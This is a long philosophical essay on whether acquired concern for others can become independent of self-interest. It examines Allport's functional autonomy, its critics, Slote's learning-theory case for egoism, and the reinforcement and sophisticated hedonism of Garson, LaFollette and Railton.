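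Garson answers that the hedonist still has more parts. She needs a desire for her own pleasure, the fixed assumption and a desire for the child's welfare, whereas the altruist needs only the desire for the child's welfare. A mutation might prevent the assumption from developing, for instance, so the hedonist would be at least slightly less reliable. Small differences in fitness can have large effects over a long enough time.

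This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on counting parts, and a design with more parts is less reliable only if the parts of both designs are equally reliable. A mutation could also damage the altruist's ultimate desire. Garson's own theory makes the comparison harder, since he thinks that ultimate desires persist only because they are associated with pleasure. If he is right, the altruist parent also depends on her feelings, even though she has no beliefs about them. Garson calls Sober and Wilson's argument strong but defeasible. In *Altruism*, Stich, Doris and Roedder (2010) conclude that neither egoists nor altruists have made a convincing case from evolution, and they expect more from experiments in social psychology. This seems right, since nobody has measured how often either design would fail.

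Sober and Wilson's argument would refute egoism if it succeeded, but it wouldn't show that self-interest can turn into love, because it concerns a desire that evolution prepares parents to have. The mother in Allport's example might have had the capacity for such a desire all along. Her fear of the neighbours would then have kept her close to the baby until a different kind of attachment began, and her love would have come after her self-interest without growing out of it.

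### When a motive's origin is evidence

A motive's origin is still relevant to whether the motive is selfish now. Suppose that a man began visiting an elderly neighbour because he hoped to inherit her house, and that he still visits her every Sunday. His history shows that he once wanted the house and believed that visiting was the way to get it. People often keep their desires and beliefs for years, so there is reason to suspect that he is still after the house, though his history doesn't prove it. When a person learned a motive as a means, it is worth testing whether it is still a means, and the history helps to identify what to test. In this case, one could see whether he keeps visiting after he learns that she has left the house to her niece.

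How much we can learn about a motive from its origin depends on what has happened since. While the neighbour's will still names the visitor, his visits fit the old motive and a new affection equally well. The particular advantages that first moved the mother in Allport's example are gone, so her history gives little reason to think she is still pursuing them. It also gives no direct evidence about later rewards, such as relief from guilt, so an egoist who thinks she now helps to get those rewards needs other evidence.

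Evolutionary history isn't evidence of this kind. The man did want the house, so he could still want it. But a mother who loves her child never set out to spread her genes and then chose child care as the way to do it, so she had no earlier aim that her love could still be serving.

Garson says that neither side in this debate should have to carry the burden of argument alone, so the altruist can't just assume that the man has grown fond of his neighbour. But an egoist who says he hasn't needs evidence that his concern still depends on something he wants for himself, because his reason for first knocking on her door doesn't show what motivates him now. In 1964 the philosopher Michael Slote tried to base a case for egoism on this kind of continuing dependence, using the theory that acquired motives die out when the rewards behind them stop.

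## Can a motive outlive the motives it grew from? Allport's functional autonomy and its critics

The theory Slote relied on already had a well-known opponent, Allport, who argued in 1937 that an adult motive can keep working after the motives behind it have gone. He called this functional autonomy. He was mainly arguing against psychologists who traced everything adults want to a few universal instincts or drives, rather than against egoists. These psychologists might explain a concert pianist's devotion to music as self-assertion or a repressed sexual wish. In the system of the British psychologist William McDougall, an enthusiastic collector of bric-a-brac, a kindly old philanthropist and a mother of many children all drew their energy from the parental instinct. Allport pointed out that the theorists' lists of basic motives differed widely, and he thought no list could cover the variety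 of things people want.

Allport held that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then sustain themselves. Any remaining tie to the earlier motives is "historical, not functional". A tree comes from a seed, but the seed does not feed the grown tree. Similarly, all of a person's motives may go back to infancy without drawing their present force from it.

McDougall, like Allport, rejected hedonism. In *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, he says that pleasure and pain usually have little influence on people who are seeking food, knowledge, revenge or the relief of someone else's suffering. Any pleasure they get is incidental. So someone could deny that love ever becomes independent of its instinct and still believe that parents want their children's good for its own sake, because the instinct may aim at that good. Allport and McDougall disagreed about what drives a mature motive, whereas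 egoism is a claim about what motives aim at.

### Woodworth's mechanisms and drives

Allport built on an idea of the American psychologist Robert Woodworth, whose *Dynamic Psychology* appeared in 1918. Woodworth distinguished mechanisms, or ways of doing something, from the drives that set them going. He thought mechanisms could become drives. A man may go into business purely to make money, but as he masters its problems he becomes interested in them for their own sake. People who need to move a heavy stone soon treat the job as a contest with the stone.

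Woodworth explained this by saying that people like to overcome difficulties when they can. A skill therefore brings a wish to use it, as long as using it still takes some effort. A chess player keeps playing because he is interested in chess, not because chess provides an outlet for a general instinct of curiosity.

Woodworth also applied the idea to social life. Children who get together want to play, not just be in the same place, and he thought adults enjoy acting in groups for much the same reason. But someone can love organising the village fete without caring how any of the villagers are doing. Woodworth traced altruism to a parental instinct that spreads from children to other people who need help, so his account of how means become ends didn't explain how people come to care about one another.

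### Ends, habits and symptoms in Allport's evidence

Allport collected a great deal of evidence, but it is very mixed. His everyday examples look most like cases of people acquiring new ends. In one, a man who first went to sea to earn a living is now a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. His longing is hard to explain as habit, since nothing in a bank would trigger a sailor's routines. But the example rules out only the need for wages as his motive. He may want to be at sea for its own sake or for the pleasure he gets from sailing.

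A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when shoddy work pays better. He might want the work to be sound, he might be avoiding shame, or he might be acting from habit. Giving him an unfamiliar material would help to separate these explanations, because his old habits would give him little guidance, and if he wanted a sound joint he would have to work out how to make one. The same doubts apply to the miser, an example the association theorists had already made famous.

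The best examples of new ends are skills that turn into interests. A student takes a course because it is compulsory, or because it meets at a convenient hour, and becomes absorbed in the subject for life. Allport also cited industrial workers who sped up when employers offered special incentives and kept up the pace after the incentives stopped. That seems more like habit, or a new idea of what the employer expects, than a love of working fast.

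The animal experiments show habits. Rats that had learned a task while hungry often kept performing it when full. Others that had learned a long, difficult path to a goal kept using it for a time after learning a short, easy one. In another study, Willard Olson put collodion, a sticky liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, which made them scratch and clean themselves, and he repeated this four days later. A month after the start, he could find no irritation under the microscope, but the rats were still making a great many cleaning movements. None of this suggests that the rats had come to value clean ears. Allport acknowledged that Olson's experiment did not show whether the scratching was permanent.

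Other examples are simpler still. A baby throws down its spoon again and again, and a mollusc that burrows with the tide keeps up the rhythm for several days in a laboratory without tides. Experiments on interrupted tasks come closer to showing a goal pursued for its own sake, because people go back to an unfinished task even when someone tries to stop them, but the motive disappears as soon as they finish.

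Tics, stammers and phobias are symptoms, which persist whether or not the person wants them to. A single accident can leave someone with a lifelong fear, and discovering its origin often doesn't help. Allport cites the writer William Ellery Leonard, who traced his phobia to an early fright from a locomotive and remained as frightened as before. These cases are good evidence that a motive can outlast what first caused it, but they are poor models for devotion. If the reluctant mother were like Leonard, she would help her son because she couldn't stop herself, and she might want to be cured.

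Hardly any of this evidence concerns other people's welfare. Allport mentions a professional hostess who grows fond of a role she once found irksome and is unhappy without it, but she may miss the role and not the guests. The mother is the only person in his examples who clearly might want someone else's good as an end. Allport argues that maternal conduct in general must be an autonomous sentiment if it is not instinctive. But it could also be an acquired motive that still depends on reward, which is the possibility he needed to exclude.

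### McDougall's objection from perfect skills

Allport took seriously an objection he found in McDougall's *Motives in the Light of Recent Discussion* (1920). If mechanisms can become drives, well-practised mechanisms should be the strongest drives. People have practised walking, talking and dressing for most of their lives, yet they walk to get somewhere and seldom just because they are good at it.

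McDougall thought motivating force comes from instincts. In *Can Sociology and Social Psychology Dispense with Instincts?*, he calls motor habits "mere inert machinery" that does nothing until an instinct sets it going. He thought sentiments such as love do move people, but only because they contain instincts. *An Introduction to Social Psychology* gives the example of a phobia of running water, in which the sight of running water becomes a new trigger for the fear everyone is born with, rather than a separate source of fear.

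This is a good reply to Allport's evidence from phobias, and it extends easily to the mother, whose son may have come to trigger a parental instinct she had all along. McDougall conceded that he couldn't prove that acquired capacities never have a force of their own, but he thought the burden of proof lay with those who said that some do.

Allport answered by amending the principle. He now said that a talent or habit drives people while it is still developing, but not once it is perfected or automatic. A child who is learning to walk will walk for the sake of walking. A new driver is eager to master the car, but once she has, driving becomes a way to get to work. Some interests last a lifetime because nobody can complete them. A scholar always has more problems to solve, and a craftsman can always improve. Allport listed art, science, religion and love as the things people never perfect.

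Allport presented this restriction as a correction of Woodworth, but Woodworth had already made it. *Dynamic Psychology* limits the driving force to mechanisms that work fairly well and are not yet fully automatic, and it makes an exception for business that has become routine. Allport corrected only the slogan that mechanisms may become drives.

The amendment also weakens much of his evidence. The scratching rats and the workers who kept up their pace were not struggling to master anything. If only unfinished skills have driving force, these behaviors must persist for some other reason, and they can't support the claim that a scientist's curiosity sustains itself. Being unfinished also doesn't seem to be enough to give a skill driving force, since plenty of people have half learned the piano and feel no urge to go back to it.

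### What is unfinished about love?

Allport doesn't say which part of love is never complete. If it is the mother's skill in looking after her son, she is like a violinist who wants to play better. Her interest should fade once the care becomes easy, and another difficult child might serve her just as well. Her motive would be independent of her old fears, but it would be a poor sort of love.

It seems more natural to say that her son's life is what remains unfinished. He is never finally safe or happy, so there is always something more to want for him. This is consistent with Allport's remark that an active motive subsides when it reaches its goal, because he also allows for latent motives, which a suitable event can easily arouse. The mother may hardly think about her son for days while he is well, then drop everything when he falls ill.

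On this reading, her concern can have independence of aim. But Allport describes motives as unresolved tensions, so an egoist could argue that the mother ultimately wants to be rid of the tension. Her son's recovery would then be only a means to that, and forgetting about him would do as well. Alternatively, the tension may simply be what it is like to want her son to recover, rather than a further problem she wants his recovery to solve. Allport's theory is compatible with either view.

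The amendment does give habit a sensible place in her life. Suppose cooking for her son has become as automatic as driving. Allport would say the skill no longer has any force of its own, so some other motive must be behind it, and that motive could be concern. But the habits Gęsiarz and Crockett describe need no such motive.

In a passage McDougall quotes, the English writer Olaf Stapledon gives a more direct account of how love for a particular person begins. He says the parental tendency first draws a parent's attention to the child. The parent can then discover that the child is a "living centre of tendencies" with its own needs, and may take up those needs as directly as she takes up hers. In this account, the new motive comes from understanding what another person needs, rather than from practice or association.

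Stapledon also claimed that awareness of any tendency, even a river's tendency to run downhill, makes us want to see it fulfilled. McDougall rejected this, saying that a thrifty Scot may look at a river and see wasted energy, and someone who lives beside the lower Mississippi may see an enemy. But he accepted a similar claim about people, that noticing someone else's desire tends to produce either a similar desire in oneself or a wish to help the other person satisfy it. Only the wish to help is concern, because a man who gets hungry when he watches others eat is not concerned about them. McDougall attributed both responses to sympathy working together with the instincts, so he saw no need for a new source of motivation.

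### Bertocci, McClelland and the 1940s debate

The philosopher Peter Bertocci published a long criticism of Allport's theory in the *Psychological Review* in 1940. Allport had commented on the first draft, and he replied in the same issue. According to Connelly's *The Role of Self-Experience in Personality Theory* (1973), one of the central issues was how the theory could account for a person's unity and continuity. If motives keep becoming independent of their sources, it isn't obvious what makes the frightened young woman and the devoted old one the same person, apart from her memory and her body. The two men became close friends and went on arguing until Allport died in 1967.

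If nothing in the mother's character guided the change from fear to love, her love might turn into something else just as easily. McDougall's instincts would provide some stability because they last for life. Allport later tried to provide it through the person's sense of self.

In his reply to Bertocci, Allport said that it was "more reasonable to take a motive at its face value" unless someone could prove that an instinct or a childhood fixation lay behind it, and he thought such proofs were rare. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a hidden source, which is where McDougall had refused to put it. The rule has some merit for judging a motive's aim, since people often know what they want, but it is much less useful for judging the motive's support, which they may know nothing about.

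In 1942 the psychologist David McClelland proposed treating functional autonomy as a case of extinction, in which a motive that seems to have outlived its rewards is dying out very slowly. Dorothy Rethlingshafer reviewed the experimental evidence for autonomy the following year.

McClelland's proposal fits Allport's animal examples very well. The rats kept to the long path "for a time", the mollusc kept its rhythm for several days, and Olson's rats were still scratching after a month. Each response outlasted its original cause, but an experiment that stops while the animal is still responding can't show that the response would never fade. Later research on extinction gives a better idea of how long learned responses can last.

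The same doubt applies to people. If the mother's concern would take sixty unrewarded years to disappear, she may die before anyone notices it fading. Her son could rely on her for life, but her concern would still, strictly speaking, be functionally dependent. A motive may also persist because new rewards have replaced the old ones. If the rat enjoys running after it has eaten, or the mother enjoys her son's visits, then the motive isn't continuing by itself.

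### Allport's two kinds of autonomy

Allport gave his final version of the theory in *Pattern and Growth in Personality* (1961). He now defined functional autonomy as any acquired system of motivation whose tensions are "not of the same kind as the antecedent tensions" from which it developed. Tarabay and Teunisse (2020) repeat this definition in an encyclopedia entry. Allport also divided functional autonomy into two types.

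Perseverative autonomy is the tendency of a mechanism, once started, to keep itself going for at least a while. According to Connelly, Allport's examples included addiction, routine and the experiments on rats. A summary from the textbook publisher McGraw Hill describes it as the continuation of basic behaviours, such as addictive ones, without reinforcement. Addiction is an odd example, because the drug keeps rewarding or relieving the person who takes it. Allport admitted in 1937 that addicts have a physical craving, although he thought habit shaped its rhythm.

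Propriate autonomy belongs to interests, values and sentiments. The name comes from "proprium", Allport's word for the self as a person experiences it. The online introduction *Gordon Allport* describes the proprium as the parts of a person's experience that seem most essential, warm and central to them. Propriate motives influence what people notice and remember, and together they form a person's self-image and way of life. Allport considered propriate autonomy the more important type and admitted that it depended on philosophical assumptions about human nature.

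The division removes some of the confusion in the 1937 evidence, because a rat's scratching no longer has to serve as evidence about a scientist's curiosity. Allport also listed motives he did not regard as autonomous at all, including drives, reflexes, habits, childhood fixations and some neuroses. So he had withdrawn part of his original case, though it is hard to see how he could exclude habits and still count routine as perseverative. He said there was no simple test of whether a motive was autonomous, and that motives could be autonomous to different degrees.

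If the mother's love is autonomous, it must be of the propriate type, since it is bound up with her idea of who she is. That might make it last, but it also raises the question of whether she stands by her son for his sake or because she could not bear to be a woman who abandoned him. A concern can be central to a person's self without being about that person, so her love could be propriate in either case.

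A larger difficulty is that the 1961 definition seems to count some self-interested motives as functionally autonomous. Suppose the mother first looked after her son for fear of the law and now does it only to avoid guilt. Guilt is a different kind of tension from fear of the law, and avoiding it is a new goal, so her motive seems to qualify. But she is still helping him for her own sake. A motive can be free of the particular motives it grew from without having independence of aim or independence of support, since both require a break with self-interest in general.

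### Does the principle explain anything?

Critics can fairly ask whether calling the mother's love functionally autonomous explains it. If the phrase means only that she still loves her son although her first motives have gone, it can't also explain why she still loves him. Connelly says that Allport had great difficulty explaining how autonomy comes about. In 1961 Allport said that autonomy came from the purposive nature of human beings, and that nobody would understand it clearly without knowing more about the brain.

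Critics are right that Allport never adequately explained the mechanism. His best attempt was the idea that unfinished activities create tension, which explains attachment to a craft better than concern for a person. He also never said which motives would become autonomous, so in hindsight his principle fits both a retired sailor who longs for the sea and one who is delighted never to see it again.

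Still, Allport's principle is worth stating even if it doesn't explain why motives become independent, because it has implications that could have been false. It implies that removing an original motive will sometimes leave the later one intact, and that tracing a phobia to its origin will often fail to cure it. His opponents' explanations were not always better. Saying that the parental instinct moves a collector of bric-a-brac doesn't explain much unless there is some independent way to detect that instinct in him. The principle is best understood as a hypothesis that some acquired motives no longer depend on their sources, and each example needs its own evidence.

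### The claim against egoism

Allport believed that his principle disposed of egoism. He said that a child starts life completely selfish and would stay "wolfish and piggish" unless its motives were genuinely transformed. Since motives are completely alterable, he argued, egoism is either a "callow and superficial" philosophy or a useless redundancy. Presumably, it is redundant if the egoist counts every motive as selfish merely because it is the person's own.

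Civilised conduct doesn't prove that motives have changed in the way Allport's argument requires, because a selfish person may learn that cooperation is in their interest. Hobbes, whose war of all against all Allport had in mind, thought that fear of death and the hope of a comfortable life gave people good reason to make peace. McDougall would also have questioned the assumption that people start out selfish. If people are born with an instinct to protect the helpless, some of their kindness need not have developed from selfishness.

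Showing that motives can change doesn't refute egoism either, since a selfish motive can change into another selfish motive. To refute egoism, Allport needs at least one acquired desire that is ultimate and is not for the person's own well-being. The workman's desire would qualify if he wants the joints he makes to be sound for its own sake. But an egoist will say that the workman wants the satisfaction of good work, and Allport's examples don't rule that out, because the satisfaction remains when the old rewards are gone.

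To show that concern for others can become independent of self-interest, Allport would need a case in which the acquired end was another person's good. His example of the mother could have been such a case, but he did not examine whether she would still care about her son if caring no longer brought her any satisfaction. Slote later used the term "functional autonomy" to argue that acquired motives may never have it.

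## If concern would fade without satisfaction, is it still self-interested?

In *An Empirical Basis for Psychological Egoism* (1964), Slote asked what would follow if Allport was wrong. He considered learning theories like those of the psychologists Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner, in which people begin with a few unlearned drives, such as hunger and thirst, and develop their other motives through reward. He argued that if such a theory were true, egoists would have evidence for their view rather than just a suspicion about other people's motives, but he didn't claim to know that any such theory was true.

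### Slote's argument

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. People's unlearned drives are all self-regarding.
2. People acquire every other motive, including concern for others, because acting on it has led to rewards that serve those drives.
3. Every acquired motive remains functionally dependent on the unlearned drives.
4. Nobody gives up a greater self-regarding reward for a smaller one in order to benefit someone else.
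5. So people are always, in the end, self-interested.

Steps 1 and 2 describe where motives come from, and a selfish origin doesn't make a motive selfish. The argument therefore depends on steps 3 and 4.

Slote's criterion for functional dependence is extinction. An acquired motive is functionally dependent if it would weaken and eventually disappear once acting on it no longer led to any primary reward, either directly or through acquired rewards such as praise. If it would persist, it is functionally autonomous. The criterion is hypothetical, so a motive can be dependent even if its rewards have never stopped.

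On this theory, if the neighbours' approval stopped leading to help or comfort, it would lose its appeal for the mother in Allport's example, and any care that depended on it would fade. If she still loves her son years later, some other reward must be sustaining her love, and without that reward it would fade as the dog's salivation did.

But step 3 doesn't establish egoism even if it is true. Slote credits the philosopher Philippa Foot with showing him this. A poor mother may need at least some return from her children to go on caring for them, and still give them more than she gets, because that need doesn't limit what she will give. She might lose heart if they never smiled at her, but that hardly means she goes without dinner to get a smile.

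Step 4 closes the gap by denying that anyone gives up more than they get. Testing it requires a way of ranking rewards that doesn't depend on the choice in dispute. Otherwise an egoist could say that whatever the mother chose must have been more rewarding. Slote took the ranking from morally neutral choices, which don't affect anyone else's good. If a woman regularly chooses the cinema over a quiet evening at home in such cases, the cinema ranks higher for her. Step 4 then predicts that she won't give up the cinema for a quiet evening just because someone else would benefit.

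### Giving up a ten for a six

Suppose that, based on the mother's neutral choices, a week by the sea scores 10 and an evening of good company scores 6. She has saved for the week by the sea when her son's roof starts to leak. She pays for the repair, even though she will lose her holiday and get only one pleasant evening with a grateful son in return.

If that description is complete, step 4 is false. Someone who believes in altruism will conclude that she cared about her son having a dry house for its own sake, and enough to outweigh her preference for the holiday. Step 3 might still be true of her, because she might have stopped helping her son years ago if he had never been good company. She would then be like Foot's poor mother, whose concern depends on a reward but isn't aimed at it.

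An egoist has to say that the description left something out. Perhaps she would have felt so guilty at the seaside that the holiday was worth only a 4 to her. This reply is fair if we can check it. The scores only rank her preferences, so the egoist can't add points for relief from guilt to the 6 and conclude that the total exceeds 10. Someone would have to offer her the evening and the relief together in another neutral choice. But the relief comes from having helped her son, and a choice that affects her son isn't neutral. So neutral choices can't directly rank the rewards that egoists most often appeal to.

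A possible substitute is to find out how much she would pay to escape an equally unpleasant feeling that had nothing to do with him. If the holiday were still worth more to her, even counting that relief, and she paid for the roof anyway, the egoist could insist on some further hidden reward. But that would replace Slote's theory with one that no choice could count against.

If she had gone to the seaside instead, that wouldn't have shown that she cared only about herself, because her son's roof might have mattered to her, but less than a holiday. LaFollette makes a similar point about competing motives. A person motivated only by self-interest would always choose the option that served it best. If she also has interests in other people, she will sometimes choose an option that serves her own interest slightly less well. Slote's egoist must deny that this ever happens, however small the sacrifice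 and however large the benefit to someone else.

If concern for others really never outweighed even the smallest advantage to oneself, that would be strong evidence for egoism, much stronger than finding that unrewarded concern fades. Such concern could do little more than decide between options that were equally good for oneself. But this is also the least plausible part of the argument, since people appear to sacrifice their own advantage for others all the time.

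### Maslow's alternative, and how Slote could be wrong

Slote contrasted the learning theory with the views of Abraham Maslow, the American psychologist known for his hierarchy of needs. Maslow thought that needs for love and respect are as much a part of human nature as hunger. In his view, these needs become prominent once people have enough food and safety, but being fed doesn't train people to have them. He also thought that someone whose needs had been well satisfied for a long time could later do without that satisfaction.

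On both theories, a mother's past satisfactions help to explain her love. On the learning theory, she must keep getting satisfaction for her love to last, whereas on Maslow's, a secure childhood might let her love a son who gives her nothing, because she has already had what she needed.

Slote accepted that the facts might go against him. People might be born with some concern for others, or some of their acquired motives might survive the loss of every primary reward, as Allport believed. People might also accept a lower-ranked reward for another person's sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evidence that other-regarding desires soon die out once they lose their connection to a person's own welfare "has not been forthcoming". The encyclopedia also says that such evidence could, in principle, show that people never pursue anyone else's good for its own sake, but that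 claim is much more doubtful.

### LaFollette on activities that never satisfy

LaFollette cites Slote's article but defends the weaker claim that a person will keep up an activity only if it satisfies what she takes to be in her self-interest. This claim is about the activity's effects and leaves open why she does it. It doesn't require every act to satisfy her, or the activity to serve her better than the alternatives would. So LaFollette keeps something like Slote's step 3 but drops step 4, and Foot's poor mother isn't a counterexample to his claim.

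His main example is a woman who enjoys meat but decides, after hearing the arguments, that she ought to be a vegetarian. At first she gives up meat out of duty and against her inclinations. If she keeps going for a few months, the new diet begins to seem normal, meat becomes less appealing, and she comes to like eating this way. If she never comes to like it, she will eventually go back to eating meat. She may then feel guilty about her weakness, or persuade herself that the arguments were no good.

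The vegetarian's commitment comes before her pleasure in the diet, whereas in the association theory a child's pleasure produces its fondness for the nurse. LaFollette thinks that doing what she believes is right gives her some satisfaction from the start, though usually not enough to sustain her for long. The rest comes from habit, and he quotes the philosopher John Dewey's view that almost any activity becomes pleasurable once it is habitual. LaFollette concludes that moral teachers should spend less time urging people to fight their inclinations and more time helping them acquire interests and habits that make acting well satisfying.

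The example illustrates LaFollette's claim but doesn't test it, because he assumes the claim is true when he works out what would happen to the woman. It also concerns her actions rather than her desires, and a woman who has gone back to eating meat may still wish she hadn't. Likewise, a mother might stop visiting her son in prison because she can't bear the visits, but still want him to be well as much as she ever did. Even if people always give up activities that never satisfy them, they might still care about others after they stop helping them.

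LaFollette also doesn't clearly distinguish between an activity's satisfying a person and its serving her self-interest. If a mother's gladness at her son's recovery is enough to make nursing him serve her self-interest, LaFollette is claiming little more than that people don't keep doing things that give them no gladness. If self-interest has to include something more substantial, such as health or money, the claim looks false, since some people ruin themselves for their children over decades. LaFollette remarks that many philosophers might find his thesis trivially true, and it nearly is if gladness is enough.

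### Garson's two kinds of hedonism

Garson developed LaFollette's suggestion into a more definite theory, reinforcement hedonism. It is about desires rather than activities, and it holds that pleasure (including the avoidance of pain) sustains them. He distinguishes it from ordinary hedonism, which he calls inferential. According to inferential hedonism, a mother wants her son to recover only because she has inferred that his recovery will bring her pleasure. According to reinforcement hedonism, she may want him to recover as an end, but the desire lasts only because it is associated with pleasure. She doesn't need to have any belief about that association.

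Garson compares a person's ultimate desires to a population under natural selection. People have many such desires, some perhaps innate and others learned. Association with pleasure strengthens some of these desires, and the rest die out.

An obvious objection is that people can want things all their lives without getting them. Garson's example is a monk who desires sex all his life but never has it. Garson says the monk enjoys imagining the desire being satisfied, and that this enjoyment is a kind of "virtual reinforcement" that keeps the desire going. A person can even enjoy imagining something she knows she wouldn't enjoy in reality. She may enjoy thinking about revenge, for example, while realising that taking it would probably be miserable. Her desire for revenge is hard to explain as the result of a belief that it would please her.

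This makes reinforcement hedonism much harder to refute with examples like Allport's. Even if the son gave his mother no rewards, she would still have the pleasure of picturing him reformed.

Garson's positive case is modest. Under his theory, reinforcement hedonism, Butler can be right that people want things other than pleasure, and Jeremy Bentham can also be right that pleasure and pain govern us. The theory also fits the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's view that the job of pleasure is to adjust how much an animal values its goals, and that pleasure is not usually one of those goals. Garson accepts that an inferential hedonist could explain Dickinson's findings too, so the findings favour reinforcement hedonism only for someone who already has other reasons to reject inferential hedonism.

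Garson then considers four objections, one of which is that Sober and Wilson's evolutionary argument might also work against his theory. But that argument depends on both kinds of parent having the same mental machinery. Reinforcement hedonism and its rivals differ on what machinery maintains desires, so we can't assume that the mechanisms they propose would use the same resources. Garson is right that the argument doesn't carry over, but for the same reason, evolution gives his theory no obvious support.

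Another objection is that a theory shouldn't count as hedonism if it lets people want anything at all as an end. Garson answers that hedonism is essentially the view that people's concern for others depends on its real or supposed effect on their own feelings, and would disappear if that link were broken. He can use the word this way, but it invites confusion, because a hedonist of this kind can believe in every case of love that an altruist believes in.

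Someone might also suspect that the theory is empty, because its defenders could apply the word "pleasure" to whatever keeps a desire going. Garson admits that this worry has some merit, since he has no precise definition of pleasure and expects neuroscience to help supply one. But he thinks a desire could in principle persist without pleasure. For example, some researchers believe that drugs can make addicts go on wanting them long after the enjoyment has faded. Garson also says it would count against his theory if a single brain process produced both pleasure and the strengthening of desires, because pleasure would then accompany the strengthening without causing it.

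Garson considers the last objection the strongest. It says that even if pleasure helps to maintain ultimate desires, other things might be able to as well. He replies that the question is empirical and that he has no argument that other mechanisms don't or can't exist. He adds that his theory gives traditional hedonists much of what they wanted without the faults of the inferential version. That may be a good reason for hedonists to adopt his theory, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept that only pleasure maintains ultimate desires. Neither Garson nor LaFollette has shown that a mother's concern would have to fade without pleasure.

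### Can a desire depend on pleasure without being for pleasure?

If reinforcement hedonism is true after all, an egoist might say that the mother's concern was self-interested all along, since it would have disappeared if she had got nothing out of it.

But two different mothers could both lose their concern in those circumstances. One wants her son to do well because she believes that his success will please her. If a doctor convinced her tonight that she would never feel such pleasure again, she would have no reason to help him in the morning. The other wants him to do well as an end, and pleasure has kept this desire strong. She could believe the doctor and still help her son, perhaps for years, until the desire faded for lack of pleasure. If we knew only that both had eventually stopped caring, we couldn't tell which was which. So the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy overstates the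 case for egoism when it suggests that fading could prove it.

Reinforcement hedonism also applies to every ultimate desire, including wanting the universe to last forever and wanting an enemy ruined however much it harms oneself. These desires may be silly or wicked, but they aren't desires for one's own well-being, as they would be if dependence on pleasure made a desire self-regarding.

The egoist can point out that, if Garson is right, pleasure determines which desires survive, whereas food and sleep only make caring possible. The mother still has her desire because it has brought her pleasure in the past, while other desires that didn't have faded. Garson himself says that, on some accounts of what a function is, producing pleasure would then be the function of her desire, and in that sense her love would exist for the sake of her pleasure.

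Even if a mother's concern for her son would fade without the satisfaction it brings her, that satisfaction may not be what she wants. Her love may likewise exist because it helps spread her genes, though spreading them isn't her aim. Suppose she falls into a coma just before her son recovers from an illness, and dies without learning of it. She got what she wanted if she wanted his recovery for its own sake, but not if she wanted it only for the pleasure it would bring her. Her desire could have the same function in both cases.

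Pleasure may also be more closely involved in wanting than Garson supposes. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers argues that to desire something is to represent it in a way that includes pleasure. When a person considers an option, she imagines the outcome and feels some pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of how she represents it. A mother who thinks about her son's recovery already finds the thought attractive. According to the publisher's description of Carruthers's *Human Motives* (2024), she needn't believe that the recovery will please her later.

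Whether this leads to hedonism depends on what pleasure is. If pleasure is just a good quality of experience, hedonism follows, and the mother is attracted by something about her own state of mind. Carruthers thinks pleasure represents its object as good, much as a visual experience represents a tomato as red. The visual experience belongs to the viewer, but what she sees is the tomato. Likewise, the pleasure would belong to the mother, but the good it presented to her would be her son's recovery. If Carruthers is right, pleasure could play a part in every decision a person makes without being the goal of any of them.

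### Railton's sophisticated hedonist

So far the second mother has had no plan to look after her own happiness. A harder case is someone who has such a plan and also seems to care about others for their own sake. Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) describes a husband who acts for his wife's sake and knows that doing so deeply satisfies him. He wouldn't have married her without expecting to be happy, and he would consider ending the marriage if it made him unhappy over time.

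He could still value her as an end, Railton argues, even if he would consider leaving. Otherwise nobody could be committed to both a spouse and a child as ends, since at most one of the commitments could win in a conflict. As Railton puts it, "strength is not the same as structure". A person values something as an end when it gives them reasons to act that don't derive from some other concern. Those reasons can be weak or strong, and other reasons can outweigh them. A commitment that collapsed at the slightest change would look more like infatuation than love, but plenty of real commitments have limits. Railton thinks a parent's commitment to a child has unusually few.

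Railton describes what he calls a sophisticated hedonist, who aims to have the happiest life he can but doesn't try to make every decision by calculating his own happiness. This hedonist notices that happy people tend to be loyal to their friends, and that seeming loyal isn't what makes them happy. So he sets out to become loyal. Railton compares him to a competitive tennis player whose obsession with winning is spoiling his game. A professional advises the player to think less about winning and more about the game itself. The player follows this advice, comes to love playing for its own sake, and wins more often. If he hadn't won more often, he would have given up the new approach.

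The tennis player cultivates a love of the game in order to win, but once he loves it, he has reasons to play besides winning. Similarly, a mother might try to grow fond of an unwanted baby because she expects to be miserable otherwise. If she succeeds, her affection need not aim at her own happiness, even though her efforts to develop it did.

Railton's hedonist must meet what Railton calls a counterfactual condition. He can do things for his friends' sake, but he wouldn't act as he does if it weren't compatible with his having the happiest life available to him. His own happiness therefore limits what he does for his friends without being his goal in doing it. Similarly, someone who keeps her promises unless doing so would kill her isn't keeping them in order to stay alive.

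Still, the hedonist's limit is very demanding, since he aims for the happiest life he can get and not just a bearable one. If he dropped a friend whenever a slightly more enjoyable one came along, we would naturally conclude that he had wanted the enjoyment all along. Railton says a sensible hedonist wouldn't keep reassessing his friendships like this, because commitments that are always under review don't bring the deeper kinds of happiness. But he admits in a footnote that it probably matters what a commitment is contingent on, and he leaves open whether commitments that depend on one's own happiness can belong to the happiest lives. He also thinks the happiest people may be those who would knowingly choose a less happy life for something else they value.

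Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that the conditions governing a relationship help make it the kind of relationship it is. A person could have all the right motives towards a friend and still be alienated from him, because she is disposed to end the friendship as soon as it fails some outside standard. They direct this objection at Railton's defence of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results, but it also applies to his hedonist. Mason (1998), in *Can an indirect consequentialist be a real friend?*, replies that Railton's condition should apply to a person's general disposition to have friends, not to each friendship separately. Someone with that disposition would keep a particular friend even when dropping him would have slightly better results.

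Mason's suggestion would help the hedonist too. A mother might have become a devoted parent because devoted parents are generally happier, and then stand by the one son who makes her unhappy. Her concern for him would no longer depend on what she gets from him in particular. Cocking and Oakley are right that a son would have reason to mind if his mother were always ready to drop him for a better prospect. But he would be objecting to how conditional her love is, and she might still want his good as an end for as long as she loved him.

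### Pettit's self-interest on standby

Few people have a plan for maximising their happiness. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, describes a more familiar way for self-interest to stay in the background. He asks how economists can explain so much behaviour by self-interest when people outside the marketplace seem to think mostly about friendship, fairness and what others expect of them. He suggests that their self-interest is "virtual" rather than unconscious. People do what friendship or politeness calls for without considering their own advantage, and they start to think about themselves only when something alerts them that they are losing too much by it.

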